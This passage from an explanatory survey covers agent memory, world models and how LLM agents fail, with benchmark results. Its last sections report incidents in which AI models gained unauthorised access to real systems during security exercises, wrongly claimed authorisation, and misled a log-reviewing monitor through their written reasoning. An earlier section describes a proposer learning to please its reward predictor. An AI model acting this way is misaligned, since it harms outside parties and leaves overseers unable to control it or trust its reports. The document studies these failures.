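- a change to the agent's own weights, after which it turns on the tap without a reminder

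Reflexion, an early example of storing lessons in notes, wrote critiques of its failed attempts. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft, had an early skill library. It stored programs that had worked and called them again in later tasks.

A note takes effect at the agent's next step, and a person can delete it, but it takes up space in the input every time the agent reads it. A weight change takes up no input space, but a lesson learned from one kitchen's unusual tap would also affect how the agent acts in kitchens with ordinary taps.

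### GLoW: notes at two scales

In the text adventure Zork1, an agent can reach the cellar, meet a troll and get no further because it left a sword behind. The game awards no points for picking up the sword, so the score doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. Kim and Hwang (2026) built GLoW for games like this one in *Dual-Scale World Memory for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*. The games come from the Jericho collection, which they had already used to test CoEx.

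GLoW's global memory covers the whole game and holds the five highest-scoring playthroughs in full. A language model reads them and lists the important situations, each with the score that earlier attempts reached from it and an estimate of how much more might be possible. For example, the cellar gets a high estimate if several good attempts ended at the troll. The model uses this list to pick a saved situation, and a program replays the stored actions to return to it.

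The local memory covers three consecutive attempts from that one situation, each up to 50 steps long. After each attempt, the model compares it with the others and with the best playthroughs, then notes which actions helped at two to four key decisions, and why. The model can credit "take the sword" this way, and the next attempt starts with that note. A Reflexion critique covers a single attempt, so the model has to guess which of its many steps caused the failure.

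An earlier version, Kim and Hwang's *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025), called both records world models. "Memory" is the better word, since they hold promising situations and useful actions but do not predict the next observation. That version tested GLoW with GPT-4.1-mini on ten games. The table compares it with ReAct, which kept no memory between episodes, and with XTX, the strongest reinforcement-learning method:

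| Game | XTX, 800,000 steps | ReAct, 1,000 steps | GLoW, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 103.4 | 48.3 | 73.0 |
| Deephome | 77.7 | 11.0 | 75.0 |
| Ludicorp | 78.8 | 19.7 | 73.7 |
| Enchanter | 52.0 | 46.7 | 61.7 |
| Pentari | 49.6 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Kim and Hwang report that GLoW needs 100 to 800 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning to get comparable results. It had the best score of the language-model agents in seven games and the best overall in three. With stronger language models, the 2026 version beat every earlier method on four of the six hardest games.

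Much of the saving comes from the pretrained model. ReAct scored 48.3 on Zork1, beating three of the four reinforcement-learning methods, which had played between 100,000 and 1.6 million steps. GLoW's own parts also mattered, since removing all of them lowered the score to 51.3 on Zork1 and from 73.7 to 22.0 on Ludicorp. Removing one part at a time gave less reliable results, because each game had only three runs and the scores varied widely.

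GLoW also needs an environment that it can restart and replay exactly, which a live website does not allow. The 1,000-step budget appears to leave out the replayed moves, since twenty attempts of 50 steps already use all of it. All of GLoW's notes come from the game it is playing, so these results don't show whether the notes would help in another game.

### Examples, skills and shared notes

An agent can use a retrieved example without anyone first drawing a lesson from it. This helps when the written lesson might be wrong, and in WorldEvolver stored transitions improved predictions far more than rules did. But the agent has to decide which details of the example still apply.

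A skill written as code replaces several decisions with one call and takes almost no compute to run. A person can read it and test it. But it repeats the same mistakes each time it runs. If a website moves a button, a program that clicks on the old position will fail every time or press something else. An agent that runs a long skill also can't check the result of each step before taking the next.

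Stored text has a similar problem. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign, because a false entry can still closely match the agent's search.

Notes can also help other agents if they leave out details that hold in only one environment. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a local memory of its own environment and all the agents a shared global memory. The location of a kettle stays in local memory, while the procedure "fill, then heat" can go into the shared memory, with general roles in place of the object names.

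A record enters the shared memory only if the evidence for it passes a threshold. Each episode contributes at most one vote for or against the record. With $s$ votes, of which a share $\rho$ is in favour, the score is

$$W = \frac{s\rho + \frac{z^2}{2} - z\sqrt{s\rho(1-\rho) + \frac{z^2}{4}}}{s + z^2}$$

This is the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of how often the record holds. A larger $z$ makes the estimate more cautious. At 95 percent confidence ($z = 1.645$), a record with three votes out of three scores 0.53 and one with 18 out of 20 scores 0.74. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore admit the record with two failures and exclude the one with a perfect but short history. The formula assumes that the votes are independent. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, in which case their votes provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

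Liao and colleagues report higher success than agents with separate memories, generally in fewer steps, on four benchmarks that include ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

### Mem-π: a model that writes the hints

*Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the store of notes with a second language model. Before the agent starts a task, this memory model reads the task and the observation, then either writes a short hint into the agent's input or writes nothing.

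Training has two stages. In the first, the memory model (Qwen2.5-7B) learns to reproduce hints that another system had drawn from recorded sessions. In the second, reinforcement learning teaches it which hints help and when to write none. For each training task, the agent makes one attempt without a hint and several with different hints. If $V_{\text{abs}}$ is the reward without a hint and $V_{\text{gen}}$ is the average reward with one, then

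$$\Delta = V_{\text{abs}} - V_{\text{gen}}$$

Suppose the agent fails without a hint and succeeds with three of four hints tried separately. Ignoring a small penalty for long hints, $\Delta$ is $0 - 0.75 = -0.75$. Training then makes the memory model more likely to write a hint for such a task, and more likely to write the kind that worked. If $\Delta$ is positive, the model learns to abstain, and the update does not change the content of its hints.

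On 165 WebArena tasks not used for training, an agent with GPT-5.4-mini completed 27.1 percent without memory, 31.4 percent with retrieved hints and 43.1 percent with Mem-π. On ALFWorld the figures were 85.3, 87.1 and 91.6 percent. With only the first stage of Mem-π's training, the agent completed 35.0 percent of the WebArena tasks.

Two examples show why Mem-π, which writes its own hints, does better than retrieving stored ones. One task asked for the top three entries of a list, but the closest stored hint came from a task about the top two, so the retrieved hint was "read the first two rows". Mem-π wrote a hint about three rows. Another task asked for the best storage for 40 game cards, and the stored hint limited the search to one type of storage case. Mem-π gave no hint, and the agent searched more widely and succeeded.

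Mem-π abstained on about 71 percent of the easiest WebArena tasks and about 13 percent of the hardest. It added an average of 138 tokens per task, compared with 225 for Memory-R1, which learns to manage stored entries.

The memory model also worked with an agent it had not trained with. It learned from the results of a Qwen2.5-7B agent, which gained 18.2 points on WebArena, but it also helped GPT-5.4-mini gain 16.0 points without any retraining. This makes a memory model useful to a builder who can't change the agent's weights. But a person can't read what the model has learned or delete one false lesson from it, and Wang and colleagues leave for future work a way to trace a hint to the sessions it came from. The training and test tasks came from the same websites, so the results don't show how well the model would work on a new website.

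### EMPO2: training with notes and without them

An agent that depends on notes fails when its search finds the wrong ones. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMPO2, which uses notes to guide the training of the agent's weights so that the trained agent can work without notes.

They start from GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that runs several attempts at the same task and makes the actions from the better attempts more likely. Only the score carries over from one attempt to the next. In a ScienceWorld task about turning on a red light bulb, an agent trained this way kept trying to focus on a bulb that wasn't in the room and never went to look for it. Its score stopped improving.

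In EMPO2, the model being trained writes a tip after each attempt, such as a reminder that a circuit still lacks its battery. On some steps of later attempts, the agent receives up to ten relevant tips, and on others none. When the agent has acted with tips, the update takes one of two forms, chosen at random. Sometimes the tips stay in the input, so the model learns to use them. At other times, the system removes them and computes the update from

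$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, u) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, u, \text{tips}_t)$$

where $u$ is the task and $s_t$ the agent's current situation. The model thus learns to take the successful action without the tip that prompted it.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on five variants of each ScienceWorld task and tested it on 20 others. ScienceWorld scores run from −100 to 100, and the WebShop column gives the success rate:

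| Method | Where the lessons are | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Nowhere | −61.3 | 7.8% |
| Reflexion | Notes | 17.1 | 28.8% |
| GRPO | Weights | 33.2 | 66.1% |
| EMPO2 | Weights, after training with notes | 75.9 | 76.9% |

EMPO2 had no notes during these tests. On WebShop it beat GiGPO, a stronger relative of GRPO, by only 1.7 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

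In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues moved the trained agents to a different kind of task and let them collect notes there with their weights frozen. EMPO2's score rose within ten steps by an average of 136 percent across three such moves. Liu and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

### LM2LM: the same records as notes and as weights

Experiments on training language models allow a more direct comparison of notes and weights. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LM2LM, which trains a model to propose changes to the way another language model trains. Each action is a proposed change, such as a different optimiser setting, and the outcome is the resulting change in the second model's validation loss (its prediction error on unseen text).

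Real outcomes are too expensive to use as rewards throughout reinforcement learning. One training run can take 45 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning might need 25,600 runs, costing over $16 million. LM2LM therefore has a frozen language model read records of real experiments and predict the gain from each proposal. These predictions are the rewards for training the proposer, Qwen3.8-27B. The frozen model is a world model by the definition used here, and its knowledge of past experiments is all in its input.

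Its weakness is that the proposer can learn to please it. Lin and colleagues write the average real gain $\bar{J}$ as

$$\bar{J}(\theta) = \hat{J}_M(\theta) + \Delta_M(\theta)$$

where $\hat{J}_M$ is the average predicted gain given the records $M$ and $\Delta_M$ is the prediction error. Training raises $\hat{J}_M$ and takes no account of $\Delta_M$. If the predicted gain climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 while the real one stays at 0.2, $\Delta_M$ has gone from 0 to −0.6 and the training has achieved nothing. LM2LM therefore runs some of the proposals that the frozen model rates highest, and adds the measured results to its records. When the records stayed fixed, the predictor ended up ranking proposals worse than chance.

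This table gives the results on held-out tasks with ordinary language models, which write one token after another. The gain is the average reduction in validation loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte:

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.94 | 70.4% |
| The same, with 300 records in its input | 4.04 | 40.8% |
| The same, fine-tuned on the 300 records | −12.19 | 71.5% |
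| The same, fine-tuned on the successful records only | −22.95 | 66.5% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6-sol, with 300 records in its input | 6.15 | 29.6% |
| LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% |

Reading the 300 records helped Qwen, but fine-tuning it directly on the same records made its proposals worse on average. LM2LM's reinforcement learning did much better, but it used many predicted outcomes as well as the real ones. LM2LM had a higher average than GPT-6-sol with records but beat it in only 51.7 percent of pairwise comparisons, so the higher average came from larger gains rather than more frequent ones.

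### Training the world model and the policy together

As an agent improves, it reaches situations that its world model was not trained on. Some systems therefore train the agent and the world model together. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists examples for web browsing, Minecraft and driving.

In *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Llama-3.3-70B agent attempted 1,516 tasks, mostly on live websites. It then trained on the attempts that the untrained Llama judged successful. On the 473-task WebVoyager test, its success rate rose from 33.0 to 38.7 percent after one round of training and did not rise further in the next two rounds.

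Fang and colleagues also trained a second copy of Llama on the recorded sessions to predict the next page. They used it to simulate sessions for tasks the agent had failed. Training on these simulated sessions brought the agent's success rate to 42.5 percent, compared with 39.0 percent for sessions invented without a world model. Looking two steps ahead before each action raised it to 51.4 percent. GPT-4o both scored the imagined pages during lookahead and graded the finished tasks, so part of the gain from lookahead may come from choosing actions that suit GPT-4o's judgment.

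The world model's predictions scored 73 out of 100 one step ahead, 52 at two steps and 45 at three. Fang and colleagues consider invented pages a minor risk because the agent is learning to choose actions, not to memorise pages. They did not measure the invented pages directly.

*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent and world model more closely together. As in WorldEvolver, the agent can revise a draft action after reading its predicted result, but COMAP then trains the world model on what actually happened. The world model's predictions are poor early in training, so a gate replaces unreliable ones with the real next observation. Another gate rejects revisions that seem unnecessary.

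Qwen3-4B averaged 60.2 percent with COMAP across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and StableToolBench, compared with 51.5 percent with the strongest method whose world model stayed fixed. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-8B, at 72.1 against 69.5 percent. Freezing the world model after its initial training cut its accuracy on ALFWorld by 27 percent for the smaller model and 29 percent for the larger. In tests of the revision step, 8 to 11 percent of revisions were harmful by Liu and colleagues' measure, meaning they turned a good draft into a failure. COMAP's initial training uses expert demonstrations and compares the success of the expert's action with the agent's, although Liu and colleagues present the method as needing no external rewards.

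When a world model and a policy are trained together, each can adapt to the other's errors. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that clicking "Cancel order" opens a page for choosing which item to cancel. The policy learns to click it, and a judge that sees only the simulated pages counts this as success. If the simulated sessions then go back into the world model's training data, both models end up with the same error about how the shop works.

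WebEvolver avoids half of this loop by training its world model only on real sessions, but its policy still learns from simulated ones. In COMAP, the world model learns from actions the agent actually carried out. LM2LM uses real runs for the same purpose, on the proposals with the highest predicted gains, where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Forgetting

Training on new lessons can also damage old abilities, which researchers call forgetting. After the first round of WebEvolver's self-training, success on the recipe site AllRecipes rose from 36 to 56 percent, but on the sports site ESPN it fell from 50 to 34 percent. Each site has only about 43 tasks, so some of the change is due to chance. In the EMPO2 experiments, agents trained with plain GRPO sometimes did worse on a new kind of task than the untrained model. Neither result is a direct measure of forgetting, which would require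 rerunning the old tasks after every update.

Two papers from November 2026 on agents that don't use language avoid the problem by protecting the trained weights, in opposite ways. *LeMémoire* (Pinon, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots whose surroundings change invisibly, for example when the floor becomes slippery. Their world model predicts compressed images and stores every transition along with the error that its original predictor made on it. A small network condenses this memory into a code of 16 numbers, which adjusts the next predictions without changing any weights.

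On PushT, a block-pushing task, LeMémoire succeeded 72 percent of the time under conditions outside its training range, compared with 50 percent for the same model trained without memory. AdaJEPA, which updates the weights on recent transitions, reached 49 percent, below the 54 percent of the original unadapted model. Updating weights did better than LeMémoire in one test, in which a robot arm moved a cube under unfamiliar dynamics, with 66 percent success compared with 61 percent. A version of LeMémoire that could read only the current episode kept less than half of the gain from memory.

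In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) store what an agent learns during an episode in its weights. The agent explores a maze but sees only a small part of it. At the start of each episode, it copies its trained networks and keeps training the copy on what it observes. Half of each training batch comes from old data, to keep the copy from overfitting to a few new steps. The next episode starts from the original weights. On the largest two-dimensional maze, this raised the scores of three agents from 46 to 185, from 72 to 240 and from 172 to 244, while a person scored 201. On the smallest maze, the strongest of the three gained nothing.

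The amount of information may explain the difference, since a change in friction fits in a few numbers but the layout of a large maze may not. The methods also have different drawbacks. Burchi and colleagues' agent must train at every step and loses what it learned when the episode ends. LeMémoire needs only one pass through a small network, but its memory starts empty in each new environment, so something outside the model has to signal that the environment has changed.

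### Choosing a place for a lesson

| Place | Takes effect | Cost in use | Capacity | Undoing a false lesson | Inspection | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text note | Next step | Tokens each time the agent reads it | Limited by search and input length | Delete it | Anyone can read it | To any model that can follow it |
| Retrieved example | Next search | More tokens than a note | Limited by search | Delete it | Readable, but the lesson is implicit | To similar situations |
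| Skill in code | Once it passes a test | Very little | Large, if the agent can find the right program | Edit or delete it | Read it and run it | Where the same commands work |
| Trained memory model | After training | One call to a small model and a short hint | Fixed by the model's size | Retrain it or turn it off | Only through its hints | To other agents on similar tasks |
| Agent's own weights | After training | None | Large, but new lessons can damage old ones | Restore an older copy and lose later lessons | Only through tests of behaviour | To every task, wanted or not, but not to another model |

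The evidence favours starting with the option that is easiest to undo:

1. Write the lesson as a note that states when it applies, and run the same tasks with and without it. If the note doesn't help when the agent reads it, the lesson is probably wrong or unnecessary, and training is unlikely to fix that.
2. If the agent reads the note but doesn't follow it, add a worked example. If the right steps are the same every time and easy to undo, turn them into a skill.
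3. If the notes help but the search keeps finding the wrong ones, consider a trained memory model. This needs many recorded tasks and a reliable signal of success, and it suits an agent whose weights are out of reach.
4. Move the lesson into the agent's weights only if it has held in several environments, over a long period, and the agent needs it in most of its tasks. Fifty notes of 30 tokens each add 75,000 tokens to a 50-step task, so the saving can be large. A rule about one kitchen's tap should stay in a note.
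5. Before using the new weights, test them without the note on unseen tasks, where they should match the old weights with the note. Then rerun a fixed set of older tasks to check for forgetting.

Even after a successful update, it makes sense to keep the notes and the records behind them. The lessons in the weights are lost when the builder replaces the backbone with a newer model, but the next round of training can start from the notes.

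## Recognising the ways such agents fail

If the kitchen agent never gets a clean mug onto the shelf, it scores zero whether it ignored a correct prediction, trusted a false note in its memory, or walked between two cabinets until it ran out of steps. An observer can usually tell these failures apart from the log if the log includes the agent's predictions and memory entries as well as its actions.

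### An accurate simulator that doesn't help

In some logs, an agent makes a mistake that one call to its simulator would have prevented, or runs the simulation and then does something else. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, measured how often this happens with nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

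Four of the tasks were interactive. Two were Frozen Lake, this time shown as pictures, and Sokoban, in which the agent must push boxes onto targets without trapping one against a wall. The other two involved finding a target in a simulated home and moving objects with a simulated robot arm. On each turn, the model could either carry out up to three actions or ask to simulate them first. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so bad predictions couldn't explain why an agent gained nothing from it.

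Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. Its prompt left out the simulator, offered it as an option, or instructed the model to simulate before acting. The table gives the average over the four tasks, and the second column shows how often a model used the simulator at least once when it was optional:

| Model | Episodes with a simulation | Success, no simulator | Success, optional | Success, forced |
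|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Giving the models an optional simulator lowered success for six of the nine, by 4 to 8 points, and forcing them to use it lowered success for all nine, by 9 to 25 points. The best result came on Frozen Lake, where one wrong step ends the episode. GPT-5 crossed 77 percent of the boards without the simulator, 89 percent when it could choose to use it and 91 percent when it had to.

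Some of the harm from forcing agents to simulate may come from the turn limit. Episodes ended after 15 turns, and in Qian and colleagues' published procedure a simulation uses a turn, as a real move does. When forced, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns, which would leave about two turns for acting. Qian and colleagues report no meaningful difference in the number of steps between conditions, but their averages rose for every model under forcing, from 7.2 to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini. An agent that runs out of turns needs a larger budget or fewer simulations, while one that misreads its simulations needs a different fix.

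Chance also affects the results, because each model attempted each task only once per condition. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the optional simulator in about one of 300 navigation episodes. Yet 31 percent of its episodes had a different outcome than they did without the simulator, and about as many changed from failure to success as from success to failure. The longer prompt or random variation must explain nearly all of those changes. Small differences between the second and third success rates therefore mean little, but the drop when models were forced to use the simulator is too large and too consistent to be chance.

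Qian and colleagues also used four sets of questions about pictures, most of them about where objects are in space. No exact copy of a photographed scene exists to serve as the simulator, so they used Wan2.1, a model that generates a short video from a written request. Seven of the nine models called it on fewer than 10 percent of questions, and GPT-5 never did. Being able to call Wan2.1 changed no model's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. Forcing models to use it lowered accuracy by up to 4 percentage points.

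#### Where the use of a simulator breaks down

To find out what went wrong, the researchers studied 60 cases by hand in which having the simulator changed the outcome, and drew up a list of causes. GPT-4o then labelled the rest, and it agreed with the human label for the main cause in 49 of the 60. They group the failures under three decisions that the agent has to make:

- **What to simulate.** In the picture questions, models often wrote vague requests. The video model returned an ambiguous scene, which confused the model further.
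- **How to read the result.** Agents often discounted what the simulator showed and became more confident in a wrong first guess.
- **When to act on it.** In the interactive tasks, agents simulated again and again without making progress, or dropped a plan that the simulation had supported.

An observer can check each of these in the log. The request should name an action that the agent is considering. What the agent writes next should match what the simulator returned, and it should make a real move within a few turns. Running the same tasks with the simulator hidden then shows whether the simulator is worth having.

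A better simulator or a more encouraging prompt helped little. Replacing the Wan2.1 simulator with the stronger Wan2.2 changed accuracy by at most a point. A prompt that favoured simulation raised GPT-4o's use of the simulator on the robot-arm task only from 12.9 to 13.7 percent. Training had slightly more effect. After training on 531 successful episodes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the simulator more often and its success on Frozen Lake rose from 45 to 48 percent, but it did no better on a set of picture questions outside its training data.

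Qian and colleagues' models mostly used the simulator to confirm a single guess. They propose that the agent instead write down several possible answers, simulate each one, and choose the answer whose predicted result best matches what it can observe. They did not test this. The nearest evidence is Gogleva's experiment with faulty organisms, where models picked the right fault far more often when the log listed the predicted effects of each fault.

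Qian and colleagues left Claude and Gemini models out of their study because of cost, and newer models have since replaced all nine that they tested. Some newer models do seem to use optional tools well. In AgenticNav, Gemini 3.7 Flash chose when to measure a distance or recall a picture, and it succeeded less often when either tool was removed. But measuring a distance is simpler than interpreting a simulated future, so the result may not carry over to world models.

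### One false statement that keeps coming back

In another kind of log, the agent's goals or summaries contain the same claim for hundreds of steps, even though no observation supports it and the actions based on it keep failing.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an early and well-documented failure. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, built an agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro that played Pokémon Blue on a public video stream. At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea, which isn't in the original game. The agent confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for the tea.

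Such errors lasted partly because of how the agent's memory worked. It kept a list of goals, replaced the detailed record of its actions with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed those summaries again every 1,000 turns. Once a false claim is in the goals and summaries, the model reads it on every turn, while the observations that might contradict it are no longer in the input. The report calls this "context poisoning" and notes that it "can often take a very long time to undo". The model can then fixate on impossible or irrelevant goals.

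*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes another example from the report. The agent might let all its Pokémon faint instead of trying to walk out of an area. The game then moves the player to the nearest Pokémon Center and takes half the player's money.

Zhang's design included a critic, a second copy of Gemini that read the agent's input every 25 turns and looked for invented facts. The report lists the critic as one of the sources of these fixations. This makes sense if the critic read the same false summary. To catch the error, a critic needs something the agent didn't write, such as the game's record of which items exist.

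To confirm this cause, an observer can trace the claim to its first appearance in the log and look for an observation that supports it. If there isn't one, the observer can delete the entry and rerun the agent from a saved point. If the agent then stops looking for tea, it was acting on the entry. If the agent writes the claim down again, the error comes from the backbone's general knowledge, and cleaning the memory won't be enough.

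Zhang's agent probably had both problems. For a second run, its prompt told the model to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. According to the report, this at least partly worked, since the agent avoided several errors that came from other Pokémon games. The prompt may also have kept the agent from using correct knowledge in a few critical places. The second run took 406.5 hours, compared with 813 for the first, but the prompt can't account for the whole gain, because Zhang had been changing the agent's program during the first run and the second run used a newer version of the model.

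Later models got much further in similar games. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Zhang raced two agents through Pokémon Crystal. The Gemini 3 Pro agent won all 16 badges and beat the hidden final opponent, while the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent won four. That is strong evidence of better play, but it doesn't measure how often either agent stored a false belief.

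The problem persisted in 2026. The essay *On getting unstuck*, about Anthropic's Claude models playing Pokémon Red, credits much of their progress to better models but adds that they still often got stuck. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7, when asked about its favourite moments of being stuck, described writing down a false belief and then proceeding as though it were true. A model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence, but this one matches the pattern in Google's report.

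### Good predictions overall, bad ones for the chosen actions

A simulator can be accurate on average and still lead the planner to poor choices. When this happens, the log shows that the planner's chosen actions do worse than the simulator predicted, even though the simulator scored well on recorded data.

As with lookahead over many candidates, the planner tends to pick actions that the simulator wrongly predicts will succeed. Suppose an agent can consider 100 actions, of which 10 would work, and the simulator is right 95 percent of the time both for actions that would work and for those that would fail. On average, it predicts success for 9.5 of the 10 good actions and 4.5 of the 90 bad ones, so about a third of the actions that look successful (4.5 out of 14) would fail. If only 2 of the 100 actions would work, that share rises to 72 percent. The planner's choices are least reliable when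 good actions are rare, which is often when an agent most needs help.

Averaging several predictions of the same action reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If the simulator always wrongly predicts that "Cancel order" will ask which item to cancel, the planner will choose that button for every customer who wants to cancel a single lamp.

The builder can score the simulator's predictions separately for the actions the planner chose and for a random sample of those it rejected, trying the rejected actions in a copy of the environment. If the simulator is much less accurate on the chosen actions, the planner is favouring actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts wrongly. The same thing happens over a whole episode when an agent succeeds in the simulator but its actions fail when replayed in the real environment, as with the prompted ALFWorld simulator.

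Checking the top-ranked actions against reality, as LM2LM did, is the most direct remedy.

Sometimes the agent causes the simulator's error by what it asks for. Wan2.1 generates a video from a description, so an agent that describes a wrong guess can receive a plausible video of it. Qian and colleagues found that such confirming queries coincided with cases where the simulator did harm. An observer can test for the problem by describing the opposite outcome to the simulator. If the resulting video is equally convincing, neither video is evidence for the outcome it shows.

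### Many plans and little progress

Some agents fill their logs with plans and predictions while the environment barely changes. Others keep moving but return to the same few situations.

In Qian's experiments, agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, in both the interactive tasks and the picture questions. This correlation alone doesn't show that extra calls cause failure, because hard tasks lead to both more calls and more failures. But the researchers identified loops of repeated actions and excessive planning as prominent causes of harm in the interactive tasks.

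The length of an agent's history can also cause a loop. *Gemini 2.5* reports, as an anecdotal observation, that once the Pokémon agent's input grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. Peng's navigation agent, by contrast, wandered for longer when it lost its summaries of where it had been. An observer can find out which problem an agent has by rerunning it from the start of the loop, once with a shorter history and once with a fuller one.

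An agent can be stuck without being in a loop. On one sloping road in Pokémon Blue, Zhang's agent landed on a spot that it couldn't walk out of because the program limited how quickly it could press buttons. It spent four hours trying to walk, use an escape rope and dig its way out, then thought of flying to another town, which worked. An alarm based only on time without progress might have stopped it before it found that solution.

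A better test is to count the different pairs of situation and action in a recent stretch of the log. Eighteen different pairs in 20 steps suggest that the agent is still exploring, while only four suggest a loop.

Once an observer has confirmed a loop, the builder can add a program that blocks the repeated action, as GTA does with directions that have failed. If the agent loops while planning, the builder can limit the number of simulations between real moves. Systems that send an action back for revision, such as HYBRID-WM, also need such a limit.

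### A memory that used to be true

If an action that has worked many times starts to fail and the agent keeps trying it, the agent may be relying on a memory from before something changed. Unlike a belief that was never true, an outdated memory is supported by real observations in the log, all from before a certain point.

To confirm the cause, the builder can rerun the task without the suspect record. If the agent then looks at the current page and succeeds, the record caused the failure. If it still fails, the environment may have become harder, or the backbone may hold the same outdated information.

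The date an agent last confirmed a memory is more useful than the number of times it has confirmed it. Suppose a fact such as a button's position has a 1 percent chance of changing each week. A year after the last check, the chance that it has stayed the same is $0.99^{52}$, or about 59 percent. That may be good enough for a click the agent can undo, but it should check again before placing an order. EvoBelief goes further. Once a rule has failed in separate episodes, it stops counting the evidence from before the change.

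A belief can also become outdated when the agent's own situation changes. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, a model correctly recognised at the start that its surroundings were simulated, but it kept describing them that way after it had reached real systems.

### Every surprise fits the same explanation

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it. Anthropic found two problems, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, the models tended to disregard or misread signs that the systems were real.

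In its log, Claude Mythos 5 interpreted signs of a real system as evidence of a good simulation. After finding many real internet addresses, the model wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment." It treated real companies' automatic responses as scripted parts of the exercise. The main thing to look for is an explanation that can fit any observation, because then nothing could change the agent's mind.

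To find out whether the model could recognise evidence of a real system, Anthropic showed each response from the incident, without its context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled evidence as real in three cases, or 1 percent of its actions. In 72 percent it described the response as part of the simulation, and in 27 percent it did not address whether the response was real. For an internal research model in another incident, the share recognised as real was 66 percent out of context and 31 percent in the original run.

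The comparison somewhat overstates the bias. The copies answered a direct question, whereas Anthropic counted what the original model wrote unprompted. The original model also had a good reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions described one. If those instructions justify 99 percent confidence in a simulation, one observation that is three times as likely on a real system should lower this only to 97 percent, so discounting a single odd response is reasonable. Five independent observations of that kind should lower it to 29 percent. Mythos 5 received far more than five, though they were not all independent, since an elaborate copy of the internet would explain many of them at once.

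#### How the belief hardened

Anthropic also paused the recording at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to a harmful plan, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged this possibility. After it had taken a few hundred actions, about 15 percent did.

The summaries that replaced the agent's long history also affected its answers. The figure fell to nearly zero after one summary and jumped to about 40 percent after a later one. A summary can therefore remove an agent's doubts or bring them back, so an observer should compare what the agent writes just before and just after each summary.

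A model's stated beliefs may not drive its actions. Anthropic edited the recording to make it clearer that the systems were real. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from 11 percent before the edit. It went ahead in about 45 percent of runs either way. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answers would stay private, in 27 percent of answers compared with 13 percent otherwise.

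In July Anthropic reported that the models appeared to act as they did because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It found hints of unstated doubts in the model's internal activity, but it considers those results inconclusive.

Reasoning of this kind can mislead a monitor too. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews logs, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed. But for the internal research model, only the written reasoning revealed the harm. A monitor should therefore review the actions both with and without the reasoning.

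A false belief about permission can do as much damage as one about reality. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly wrote that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

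#### What reduced the problem

A plain statement worked better than clues. When Anthropic added a line to tell Mythos 5 that a host was on the public internet and not a copy, the model stopped pursuing its plan by the original route in every run, but in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The timing of a reminder mattered as well. Anthropic inserted a message restating which systems were part of the task:

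| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

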